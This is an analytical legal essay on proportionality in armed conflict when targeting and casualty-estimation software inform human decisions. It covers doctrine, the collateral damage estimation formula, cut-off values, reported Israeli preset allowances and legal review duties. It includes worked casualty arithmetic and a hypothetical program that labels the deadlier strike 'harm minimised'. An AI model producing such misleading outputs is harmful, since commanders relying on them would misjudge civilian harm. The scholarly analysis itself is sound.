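# Meaningful human control and legal duties when software informs proportionality judgements

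## The rule, the decision-maker and the computed output

The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The law assigns this decision to the people who plan or decide on the attack. Armed forces now give those people software that finds and ranks possible targets and forecasts how many civilians a strike would kill.

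In a hypothetical case, a program combines drone video, phone signals and older intelligence reports, and flags a four-storey building as a possible enemy command post. A second program uses the building's dimensions, a type of bomb and the time of day to forecast six civilian deaths. An officer reads both results on a screen, judges the attack acceptable and approves it, and an aircraft releases the bomb twenty minutes later.

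Formally, the officer judged that six deaths were acceptable. But the officer did not pick this building out of the thousands around it or count the residents, and may have had no way to check how either program reached its result. One program classified the building and the other forecast a number, and neither weighed the deaths against the value of destroying the post. If the officer simply accepted what was on the screen, possibly nobody made that comparison.

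A computed output is any estimate, classification, ranking or recommendation that software produces and a person then uses, such as the proposed building and the figure of six. The proportionality judgement follows, and is the decision about whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The final act is the step that causes the effect, here the release of the bomb.

### The rule and its neighbours

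The proportionality rule appears twice in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits disproportionate attacks by classing them as indiscriminate. Under Article 57(2)(a)(iii), "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must refrain from launching one that they may expect to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty defines an "attack" as any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence.

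Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so lawyers measure the decision against what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information reasonably available at the time. An unforeseeably high civilian death toll does not by itself make a strike disproportionate, and a strike that by luck kills nobody may still have been unlawful. The harm side covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, alone or combined, so a forecast that counts only deaths is incomplete. A vague hope of weakening the enemy is not a "concrete and direct" advantage. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" harm and no fixed ratio of harm to advantage, so six deaths might be excessive for one parked lorry but acceptable for a headquarters that is directing an offensive.

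Proportionality only matters once an attack has passed the test of distinction. Under that test, forces may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about whether a house, a school or a place of worship is serving a military purpose, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is not. If the building in the invented case is only a block of flats, the attack is unlawful however low the casualty forecast.

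*Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, NATO's 2021 manual, warns in a footnote that calling something a "target" does not mean forces may lawfully engage it, and that a legal assessment must come first. NATO staff keep a separate list of candidates that nobody has yet validated. In legal terms, a program that "proposes a target" has proposed a candidate. When NATO planners apply the distinction test and classify a dual-use facility, one with both military and civilian functions, as a military objective, they must still assess proportionality.

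Attackers also have duties of precaution, most of them in Article 57. They must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective, a duty known as target verification, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack, even if the officer has already approved it.

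In the invented case, precautions might mean checking the building again with a second sensor, using a smaller bomb, or waiting until the bakery has closed. An officer who skips a feasible precaution can breach Article 57 even if six deaths would not have been excessive. These steps also change the casualty forecast. The smaller bomb might lower it from six to one. Casualty software is therefore more useful when staff run it several times, with different weapons and strike times, than when it gives an officer one number to accept or refuse.

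### People who plan or decide

The phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" refers to people, and it can cover several at once, since one team may build the file on a target and another officer approve the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to assist victims of war, takes the phrase to exclude machines. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025, the ICRC argues that machines may carry out certain technical tasks, but that the humans who use a system, and not the system, must comply with the law. Individuals must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. The ICRC accepts that careful use of software may give commanders a fuller picture and help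 them choose weapons that cause less civilian harm.

Some militarily important states have not joined the Protocol. A United Nations list of parties as at 14 June 2024 includes the United States and Israel only under Protocol III, a later treaty that created an additional protective emblem, and does not include Türkiye, India, Iran or Pakistan at all. The rule still binds these states through customary international law, which develops from consistent state practice and applies whether or not a state has ratified a given treaty. The United States accepts proportionality as part of the law of war. It and Türkiye also belong to NATO, whose doctrine calls for an assessment of distinction, proportionality and precautions before any engagement. However, a lawyer for a non-party can accept the principle and still dispute whether custom contains every clause of Article 57.

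### Where software enters the targeting cycle

In a large modern force, a staff rather than a single officer usually plans an attack, using a routine called the joint targeting cycle. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the cycle in six phases. The phases overlap and repeat, and staff may carry out some steps at the same time. NATO uses a similar cycle.

The cycle begins with the *commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent*. The commander sets priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and can delegate the power to validate those targets. Software plays a smaller part at this stage, though staff may later turn the commander's criteria into settings for a program that searches for targets.

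Software can do far more in *target development and prioritization*. Analysts study an adversary's systems, such as its fuel supply, down to individual sites and parts of sites, and work out what action against each would serve the commander's objectives. A program can sift sensor data, flag a building and rank it against others, and the first program in the invented case belongs in this phase. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examined the reported use of such systems by the Israel Defense Forces since 7 October 2023. They argue that the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, well beyond helping with background analysis. Their case study relies on others' reports about the systems, so it is better evidence that software is used for these tasks than of how carefully anyone checked a particular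 output.

During *capabilities analysis*, staff match the available weapons to the target and look for the best option. They usually also produce the collateral damage estimate at this stage, which is a forecast of the civilian harm an attack would cause. NATO calls the estimate an "approximation", though the officer's screen may show only a single number, such as "six". According to the ICRC, some states have computerised the casualty forecast, and their commanders use it as one source of information when they assess proportionality.

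In the *commander's decision and force assignment* phase, the earlier work is combined and matched with the available forces, sensors and weapons. The officer in the invented case gives approval at this point. In *mission planning and force execution*, a unit then plans the strike in detail and carries it out. Software may help the crew find and track the target, and new information may oblige someone to call off the attack. *Combat assessment* then measures how well the earlier phases worked. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. Anything the assessors miss, such as bodies under rubble, will also be missing from the experience they draw on for the next estimate.

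The time available for these judgements varies widely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish deliberate targeting, which covers known targets that planners can schedule, from dynamic targeting, which covers targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24-hour period. The legal questions are the same in both, but in dynamic targeting people have less time to answer them, and a computed output may make up a larger share of the information they have.

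In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe how a decision to use force can originate in any of the phases before the strike. Their account fits the invented case better than an organisation chart, which would place the proportionality judgement in the commander's decision. Before the officer looked at the screen, software had already affected which buildings were on the list and how many civilians the file showed.

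The ICRC warns that when several systems feed one process, an error in one can cause errors in the others. Suppose the first program applied the label "command post" wrongly and the people on the top floor were office workers. If the second program uses that label, it may count those workers as soldiers and leave them out of the civilian total. One mistake about distinction would then produce both a false target and a casualty figure that makes the attack look more acceptable than it is. An officer who checked only the second program's arithmetic would not find the mistake.

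The American manual of 2018 already had an appendix on targeting automation, but such tools are now used more widely. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes AI-based decision support as fully integrated into contemporary armed conflicts and used mainly in planning, targeting and evaluating effects, before force is used.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

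Both programs in the invented case are decision support systems, which inform or recommend while a person makes the final decision. Blanchard and Bruun divide the functions of such systems into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for example, where enemy troops will move) and recommending an action. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention in those tasks. It need not contain any artificial intelligence, and some classifications include landmines. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase of the cycle, while decision support systems can be used in several phases.

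In practice, autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ in what happens after an error. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier can strike it at once, while the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

The person responsible also has to make a different judgement in each case. According to the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons (2021), the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the precise time or place of the strike. That person has to judge proportionality in advance, for a range of possible strikes within some area and period. The officer with the casualty forecast judges a strike on one building at one hour, which is much closer to the situation that Article 57 describes.

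On this comparison, decision support is the easier case for the law on paper, but Blanchard and Bruun caution that its distinction from autonomous weapons can blur in practice, depending on how forces deploy the systems. An officer might receive a new building every twenty seconds, see an address and a number, and know that superiors expect approval. The software would still be decision support by definition, but the officer would add little except a short delay. The ICRC uses the term "human rubber stamp" for a person who attacks solely on the strength of a system's output, without considering the other information reasonably available. It also recommends a complete ban on one combination of the two technologies that leaves out the officer altogether, in which decision support software generates target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons designed or used to target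 people autonomously.

Meaningful human control is the proposed requirement that a person have enough understanding, time and authority for the decision to be theirs in substance. Protocol I does not contain the phrase, and supporters of the requirement define it in different ways.

Physicians and pilots are useful comparisons because they have faced a version of this problem for some time. A physician is legally responsible for giving a treatment that software may have recommended. A pilot in command is legally responsible for the aircraft's flight path even when a computed warning or instruction prompts a change to it, sometimes with only seconds to respond.

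## Which parts of a proportionality judgement a machine can compute

In the invented case, the software identified a building and gave the officer a casualty figure, but it did not assess whether six deaths were too many. A program could do that only if every part of the judgement could be calculated.

A proportionality judgement has four parts: estimating the civilian harm, estimating the military advantage, comparing the two, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. The treaty does not list these as separate steps, and commanders often combine them, but each involves a different mix of facts and values.

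| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What is a question of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate civilian harm | The weapon, fuse and aimpoint; the buildings nearby; how many people are in them, and when | A forecast of deaths, injuries and damage | Which harms to count, and how much caution to build in |
| Estimate military advantage | The target's function; the commander's plan; the chance that the strike works; how fast the enemy could recover | A description of what the attack would gain | How much that gain matters |
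| Compare them | The forecast and the description | A statement of how much harm the attack would cause for how much gain | How to set lives against a military gain when the two share no unit |
| Decide whether the harm is excessive | The comparison and the legal standard | Yes or no | Where acceptable harm ends |

Software has most to offer on civilian harm, where most of the inputs are physical facts.

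### Estimating civilian harm

Most of the American method for forecasting civilian harm is arithmetic that an analyst can do by hand. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets it out in five levels. Later editions have replaced this one but kept the five levels.

Analysts first draw a circle around the target to mark the area where the weapon poses more risk to civilians or their buildings than the method allows. If nothing civilian is inside the circle, they rate the strike "low" and stop. Otherwise they rate it "high" and go on to the next level, which uses finer detail and usually puts more restrictions on how the crew may deliver the weapon.

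- **Level 1** uses one radius big enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. Analysts also confirm that someone has positively identified the target, and check whether it serves civilians too.
- **Level 2** narrows the radius to precision-guided weapons.
- **Level 3** looks at the particular warhead and fuse.
- **Level 4** takes account of how nearby buildings are constructed. It generally requires bombs to explode underground or inside the target, so that soil or walls absorb the fragments.
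- **Level 5** estimates the number of casualties.

The radius already includes a value judgement about acceptable risk. At Levels 1 to 3, it marks the distance beyond which a standing, unprotected person has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound, and people chose that threshold over a stricter one such as 1 per cent. Fifty people just outside the radius could in theory suffer almost five serious wounds, and the strike would still rate "low". The real risk would usually be smaller, because the published tables round the radii up.

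Only Level 5 produces a headcount. For each affected building, analysts calculate:

*casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. For a building struck by blast, the value depends mainly on whether any part of the building falls in the inner half of the radius.

Suppose a three-storey block of flats measures 50 by 40 feet, which makes 6,000 square feet of floor, and a quarter of it lies inside the radius. The affected area is then 1,500 square feet. If the population table lists eight people per 1,000 square feet at night, that area holds 12 people. The estimate is three casualties with a factor of 0.25 and 12 with a factor of 1.0, so moving the aimpoint a few metres could divide the forecast by four. If the table lists two people per 1,000 square feet by day, a daytime strike with the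 lower factor gives an estimate of 0.75, which analysts round up to one.

This estimate helps an officer choose a bomb and a time, but it is rough. The formula does not separate the dead from the wounded. Unless someone has better intelligence, the density figures describe typical flats in a region, not the families in this one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody present the result as a precise casualty count.

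The method assumes that the weapon works as designed. It does not count people whose presence analysts cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition, and lasting harm to civilian life. If a strike would unavoidably hit a power line that serves civilians, and nothing else civilian is at risk, analysts rate it "5 Low", presumably because no civilians are expected to be there. The officer has to consider the blackout separately when judging proportionality.

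The US military still teaches the five levels. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course, and military schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same materials. In the practical exam, students get 90 minutes if they use an electronic worksheet and 105 if they use a calculator. The course introduces the automated software only after the exams and does not test students on it.

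Automating this arithmetic changes little except its speed. Software makes a bigger difference when it supplies the inputs, for example by counting people in drone video or estimating from phone signals how many residents have left. Any error in those inputs carries over into the result.

A simpler forecast shows how far. An analyst believes that a target building holds 12 civilians, each with a 0.6 chance of dying, and that 20 more people next door each have a 0.1 chance:

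*12 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1 = 9.2 expected deaths*

But displaced families have moved into the target building, and it in fact holds 200 people:

*200 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1 = 122 expected deaths*

The arithmetic is correct both times, and only the headcount differs. The strike would probably kill more than a hundred people. Misidentified targets are an even bigger problem, since they cause most collateral damage incidents, according to a footnote in the American instruction.

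A program could include some of this doubt in its calculation. If the analyst thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the building held 200 people, the expected toll would be 0.9 × 9.2 + 0.1 × 122, or about 20. That is more than double the original figure, although the analyst still thinks 12 occupants is by far the most likely number.

An average can also conceal how the risk is distributed. A figure of 7.2 deaths among the 12 occupants could mean that each person faces a separate 60 per cent risk, in which case about seven would probably die. It could also mean a 60 per cent chance that the building collapses and kills all 12, and a 40 per cent chance that everyone survives. Showing the officer the range of possible death tolls with their probabilities would distinguish these cases, but the officer would then have to make a further value judgement about how much weight to give the worst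 case.

### Cut-off values and the power to approve

Once analysts have a casualty estimate, the American method compares it with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number that political leaders or senior commanders set for a particular operation. If the estimate is at or below the cut-off, the strike is rated "5 Low" and approval stays with the commander whom the rules of engagement authorise. If the estimate for every version of the strike exceeds the cut-off, the rating is "5 High" and approval moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it.

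The cut-off can change the plan as well as who approves it. In the example of the flats, a cut-off of two would rule out the night strike at that level of command, because the estimate for that strike is three. The daytime strike, with an estimate of one, could go ahead under the label "day attack only".

A "low" rating therefore means low relative to the cut-off for that operation. The same estimate of three would rate "high" under a cut-off of zero and "low" under a cut-off of ten. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the cut-off was reportedly 30. The law did not change between campaigns. Governments change the cut-off for policy reasons, such as the concerns of an allied country, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that nothing in the method limits or increases anyone's obligations under the law of war.

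The cut-off determines who may approve a strike, but not whether the strike is proportionate. With a cut-off of ten, the forecast of 9.2 deaths rounds up to ten and the local commander may approve the strike. If the target is an empty guard post that the enemy could rebuild by the next morning, ten deaths would almost certainly be excessive, making the strike unlawful even though the commander had the authority to order it. The forecast of 122 deaths would go to the Secretary of Defense, who would have to apply the same proportionality rule. In principle, an attack that stopped a much larger military operation might justify even that number.

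The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, the CICDE (2014), similarly describes the whole method as "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework". But numbers like these can shift from supporting a decision to restricting it. The American instruction lists five questions that staff must answer before an attack. The last is whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and whether someone more senior needs to decide. The instruction's appendix on casualties repeats only the part about seniority, although the same page states the proportionality rule in full. An analyst working through the appendix has a formula for casualties and a cut-off value for referring the decision up the chain of command, but no procedure for deciding what is excessive. The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, a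 trade publication.

Accounts of Israel's campaign in Gaza describe a more troubling use of preset numbers. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted strikes that would kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it.

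The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said that analysts examine targets independently, and that its procedures require an assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike.

The evidence for preset allowances is stronger than the evidence about Lavender itself. In December 2024 Patrick Kingsley and colleagues reported in *The New York Times* that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day's attacks but said its methods were lawful. Accounts of what Lavender did and how quickly officers approved its suggestions still depend heavily on anonymous sources whom the military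 contradicts.

If the sources are right, an allowance of 15 deaths for any junior militant is a problem both because of the number and because it treats all junior militants as equally valuable targets. One might be about to fire a rocket at a town, while another might be a part-time guard asleep at home. An officer who checks only that the estimate is below 15 has estimated the harm, but whoever wrote the order made the rest of the judgement in advance, for thousands of people they knew nothing about.

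### Putting a number on military advantage

Military advantage can't be looked up in a table, as population density can, but some of its components are factual. Engineers can estimate the chance that a bomb destroys a bridge, and analysts can estimate how many days the enemy would need to repair it. But the advantage depends as much on what the commander plans to do during the repairs as on the damage to the bridge, so a three-day delay might decide a battle or make no difference.

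Some researchers have tried to formalise the rule anyway. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describe a hypothetical targeting system that applies the legal tests itself. They write the proportionality test as a fraction:

*incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p*

The formula divides expected civilian harm by anticipated military advantage. It treats an attack as lawful if the result is no greater than *p*, the point at which harm becomes excessive. It covers every step after the two quantities have been estimated.

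Suppose the system scores advantage from 0 to 10 and *p* is 1. A large bomb by day would cause 9.2 deaths for an advantage of 8. The ratio of deaths to advantage is 1.15, so the attack is unlawful. A smaller bomb at night would cause three deaths for an advantage of 6, and its ratio of 0.5 passes. If someone raises the large bomb's advantage score from 8 to 10, its ratio falls to 0.92 and it passes too, even though nothing about the building or its residents has changed.

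The system's output depends mostly on the scores, which Kwik and colleagues propose to get from people. Human annotators would score possible results of attacks by how far each one serves a given value, such as military advantage or civilian life. A machine-learning model would learn from those labels and predict scores for new cases. The system would then multiply the scores by the probabilities of the results to get an expected value for each option.

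The design separates a part that perceives and predicts, which may use neural networks that nobody can fully explain, from a part that applies the legal tests through explicit rules. Its designers see this separation as a strength because a reviewer could read the legal reasoning. But the explicit rules do little more than compare numbers, such as checking that 1.15 is greater than 1. A reviewer could not see why the advantage was scored 8 and not 10, because that score would come from the part that cannot be read or from annotators who had never seen the commander's plan.

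Kwik and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the law treats these assessments as qualitative and does not hold commanders to rigid standards. They are right about the law, but a court can ask a commander to explain an assessment and can test the explanation against the orders and intelligence of the day. It has much less to question in a predicted score of 8. Kwik and colleagues take no position on whether anyone could build the components, and they do not suggest a value for *p*. They do show that a programmer could write the tests down, which was their aim.

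Two of their other tests are easier to defend, at least in part. When an attacker can choose between several targets that offer a similar advantage, the system picks the one that would cause the least harm. This requires no exchange rate between lives and military gain, only that the advantages are about equal and that one casualty estimate is lower. The same reasoning applies to a choice between two bombs that would destroy a target equally well. Software that compares hundreds of combinations of weapon, angle and time of attack could find a safer one that a tired planner would miss.

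The other test, for minimising harm, selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, so it again relies on an exchange rate between the two. An attack that kills four people for an advantage of 10 has a ratio of 0.4, while one that kills three for an advantage of 6 has a ratio of 0.5. The system would therefore select the attack that kills four. That may be lawful, since the duty to minimise harm extends only to what is feasible, and commanders may consider whether an attack would still succeed. But a program that reported "harm minimised" after selecting the deadlier option would mislead the officer reading it.

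### The 200-metre rule in Gotovina

A case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia shows what can happen to a fixed number when judges examine it. In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns held by Croatian Serbs. Years later, the trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets or at the towns themselves.

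The trial judges treated any shell that landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target as aimed at that target, and took shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack on civilian areas. Largely on this basis, they found in April 2011 that the shelling had been unlawful, and they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

The appeal judges rejected the 200-metre rule in November 2012. Witnesses had explained that the accuracy of artillery depends on factors such as range, wind and weapon type, but no evidence supported 200 metres as the right margin of error. The trial judges had also applied the same margin in all four towns, although the guns had fired from different distances. The appeal judges overturned the convictions by three votes to two, and Gotovina went free.

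The 200-metre rule was mainly about distinction, because the trial judges used it to infer what the gunners were aiming at. But the judges also made a proportionality finding. Croatian forces had fired twelve shells at an apartment building in Knin where they believed the Serb leader Milan Martić was, and the trial judges held that the risk to civilians was excessive. On appeal, the majority criticised this finding because the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made any findings about the resulting casualties or damage.

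The appeal judges objected that the figure of 200 was unsupported by evidence and applied without regard to the circumstances. They did not say that courts must avoid numbers, nor did they offer a better one. The same objection would apply to a value of *p* that a programmer had chosen for every attack in a war, or to a population density taken from a table when officers had better information about the building.

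### Whether numbers displace judgement

Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that decision support systems threaten to reduce proportionality to a computation and push aside the legal and ethical reasoning that the rule requires. In this account, armed forces already treated civilian harm as a quantity by using casualty models and cut-off values, and faster software extends this approach to many more strikes. Harms that are hard to count, such as grief, displacement or the loss of a town's only clinic, are then left out of the discussion.

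Other legal scholars make a narrower objection to software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. A machine-learning system predicts from patterns in earlier cases. The law requires a judgement about the particular attack, including its plan and the people nearby, and the most important detail may have no precedent in the data. These scholars add that a commander is supposed to appreciate what it means to take a life, which a statistical model cannot do.

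There is decent evidence that numbers can lead people to neglect the legal question. The American appendix, which leaves out half of that question, is a small example, and the Israeli allowances, if the reports are accurate, would be a very large one. A commander may also become attached to whichever figure appears first, although whether people defer to computed outputs is a question for experiments.

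But the objection can make judgement without numbers sound better than it is. An officer who approves a strike because the harm "seems acceptable" has also weighed lives against military advantage, but has left no record of how. One officer could accept two deaths for a target and another in the same headquarters could accept 20 for an identical one, without either noticing the difference. If both had written down their estimates, someone could at least ask why they differed.

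Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch has defended cut-off values on roughly these grounds. Defense Daily quotes her as saying that without such a number there is no "forcing mechanism" to make officials discuss which civilian casualties they would accept. Holewinski had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights. Her support is notable because human rights groups might seem the most likely to oppose a quota for civilian deaths.

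Written forecasts also allow people to find errors. If analysts predict 50 deaths over a series of strikes and investigators later count 150, the method is underestimating deaths by a factor of three, and people can correct it. The same check can show that forecasts are too high and that commanders have been giving up lawful attacks unnecessarily. Defense Daily reported that supporters of recalibration make both points.

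Someone has to count the actual harm before an estimate can be checked against it. An estimate that nobody has compared with the outcome has not been reviewed, even if it looks open to review. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studies civilian harm, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differ, and that statistics on the accuracy of the estimation tools are practical and necessary. The publication also reported that the apparent lack of such checks had weakened confidence in the cut-off value.

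The Gotovina appeal supports the reply to Dorsey in one respect. The appeal judges could identify the flaw in the 200-metre rule because the trial judges had stated the rule. If the trial judges had written only that the shells fell "too far" from military targets, the flaw would have been much harder to find.

On balance, the case for explicit numbers is strong for civilian harm but weak for the rest of the judgement. Officers should want a casualty forecast, preferably given as a range with its assumptions visible, and they can use it to compare weapons without deciding what a life is worth. They would do better to state the military advantage in words, such as "stops the enemy from crossing the river before Thursday", because another person can dispute that claim and later check whether it was right. A score of 8 out of 10 is much harder to review. Investigators can count the dead and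 find out whether the enemy crossed the river, but nothing they find will show that a *p* of 0.92 was acceptable and one of 1.15 was not.

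## Who holds the legal duty when software shapes an attack

A company wrote the program that produced the figure of six deaths on the officer's screen, a defence ministry bought it and an analyst ran it. The law of armed conflict imposes duties at most steps between buying the program and releasing the bomb. Nearly all of these duties fall on the state and its armed forces rather than the company.

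### Legal review before the software is used

The earliest duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which applies in peacetime and in war. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer may be a standing committee, a single official or a commander in the field. A reviewer can reject a system or attach conditions to its use, such as keeping it out of cities.

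The casualty program is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that targeting software can still be a "means of warfare", a term lawyers use for equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. On this reading, software that processes information for targeting needs review, while software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. Buchan says Lavender needs review, as does Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings as targets, even though people make the final decisions. The program that flagged the command post clearly needs it too. The casualty program proposes no targets, but officers use its figures to choose bombs and approve strikes, so the same reasoning should cover it.

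Buchan's reading is persuasive, but not every state follows it. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, does so as a matter of policy, and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Under that approach, it reviews decision support software only if the software is an integral part of a weapon, like a targeting sensor built into a missile system. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. Others may do so in secret, since states usually keep the results confidential.

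A review can also approve software that later contributes to unlawful attacks. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass one. Their main concern is how armed forces use such systems, especially how quickly the systems produce targets and how many they produce. Project Maven, an American military system, began as a tool for analysing video, but operators later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change can call for a fresh review.

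Buchan agrees that a material change requires a new review but rejects continuous review throughout a system's life, which Assaad and Dorsey think machine learning may require. The two positions may be closer than they look, because testing is a large part of a review. If a supplier retrains the casualty program every week, someone has to test each version to find out whether the change was material.

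### Planners, lawyers and commanders

Once the software is in use, the main duties pass to people in the headquarters. Article 57 binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and states once disagreed about how far down the ranks that phrase reached. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that states no longer accept that limit in practice. The British military manual extends responsibility to anyone with any discretion in how the attack is conducted, including "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative".

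In the invented case, the approving officer clearly meets that test. The analyst who chose the aimpoint and the population figures for the casualty program probably does too, and an aircrew that is free to abort may as well. A technician who only keeps the servers running does not.

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but the commander remains responsible for the decision. Under NATO doctrine, lawyers consult with the targeting staff during target development, early enough to ask why a program labelled a building a command post. An adviser who sees only the finished file can say whether an estimated six deaths would be excessive, but cannot tell whether the estimate is right.

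Under Articles 86 and 87, commanders must prevent breaches where they can, report or punish those that occur, and make sure that their forces know the law. A superior who had information pointing to a coming breach and failed to take feasible steps against it may face criminal or disciplinary consequences. Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, adds in *Command Responsibility* (2021) that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and cannot rely on assurances that they should have known were unreliable. A general who learns that staff approve a hundred buildings a day as targets, spending 20 seconds on each, should therefore investigate, even if no single approval has yet gone wrong.

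The state is responsible for all of these people. Article 91 makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". General international law also attributes the conduct of government officials to the state, so the state is responsible if a ministry skipped the Article 36 review. A claim against the state therefore does not require showing which official made the mistake.

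### The four parts of target verification

Target verification is the part of Article 57 that software affects most directly. Sari divides it into four parts:

- **Information gathering** is the collection of evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Reliability assessment** is the judgement of how far that evidence deserves trust.
- **Legal characterisation** is the decision that the target meets the legal definition of a military objective.
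- **Individuation** is the confirmation that the person or object about to be attacked is the one that the earlier steps concerned.

Sari developed this division for autonomous weapons, but it also works for decision support. Applied to the invented case, it looks like this:

| Part | What software can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Collect and combine drone video, phone signals and old reports | Decide what else they could feasibly collect |
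| Reliability assessment | Flag contradictions and give a confidence score | Decide how much confidence an attack requires, and whether the score is sound |
| Legal characterisation | Compare the building with a profile of a command post | Write the profile, and decide whether this building meets the legal definition |
| Individuation | Match the building in the live video to the one in the file | Make sure that a reliable check happens shortly before the strike |

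Individuation is easy to overlook because staff work mostly on files and may validate a target days or weeks before an attack. If an enemy headquarters moves out of a building in the meantime, every document about the building could have been accurate when written, and the bomb would still hit a block of flats. Danish and Norwegian military manuals therefore provide that a target's place on an approved list does not discharge the duty to verify it, which continues until the attack begins.

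Sari uses two weapons to show how the work can shift towards a machine. The Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles over an area, listens for enemy radar and dives onto the source. People complete the legal characterisation beforehand by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, and they load a library of radar signals. After launch, the Harpy detects a signal, compares it with the library and selects the particular radar to strike. Little can go wrong between the legal characterisation and the Harpy's selection, because the signal that the Harpy matches is also what makes the object a target.

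The other example is a hypothetical use of the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition, to search an area for several kinds of military vehicle. The bomb would rely on learned visual features in place of the legally relevant facts, and the features might not match those facts. If it could also adjust its own target profiles, it would begin to redo the legal characterisation that people had supposedly finished. The building-finding program has the same weakness, because heavy phone traffic and frequent visitors may suggest a command post but also fit a clinic.

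Opinion is divided on how much of this work the law allows a machine to do. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the position that the user of an autonomous weapon must make the whole legal assessment at activation, for every strike that might follow. Sari objects that verification concerns a specific object, and at activation nobody yet knows which object the weapon will select. If so, either no autonomous weapon can ever comply with the law, which the ICRC does not claim, or machines may do some of the legal work.

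Sari takes the second view. On Sari's reading, people must verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than a machine can, other things being equal. But if the military disadvantage of involving people would far outweigh the added protection, Sari sees nothing in Article 57 against giving all four parts to a sufficiently capable system.

The same timing problem affects proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm from a strike before knowing its target. Sari describes three ways for users of an autonomous weapon to comply. The weapon could send its sensor data back to a person, make the proportionality judgement itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians or their property might be at risk. Sari considers current AI incapable of making that judgement, and the third option would rule out many attacks.

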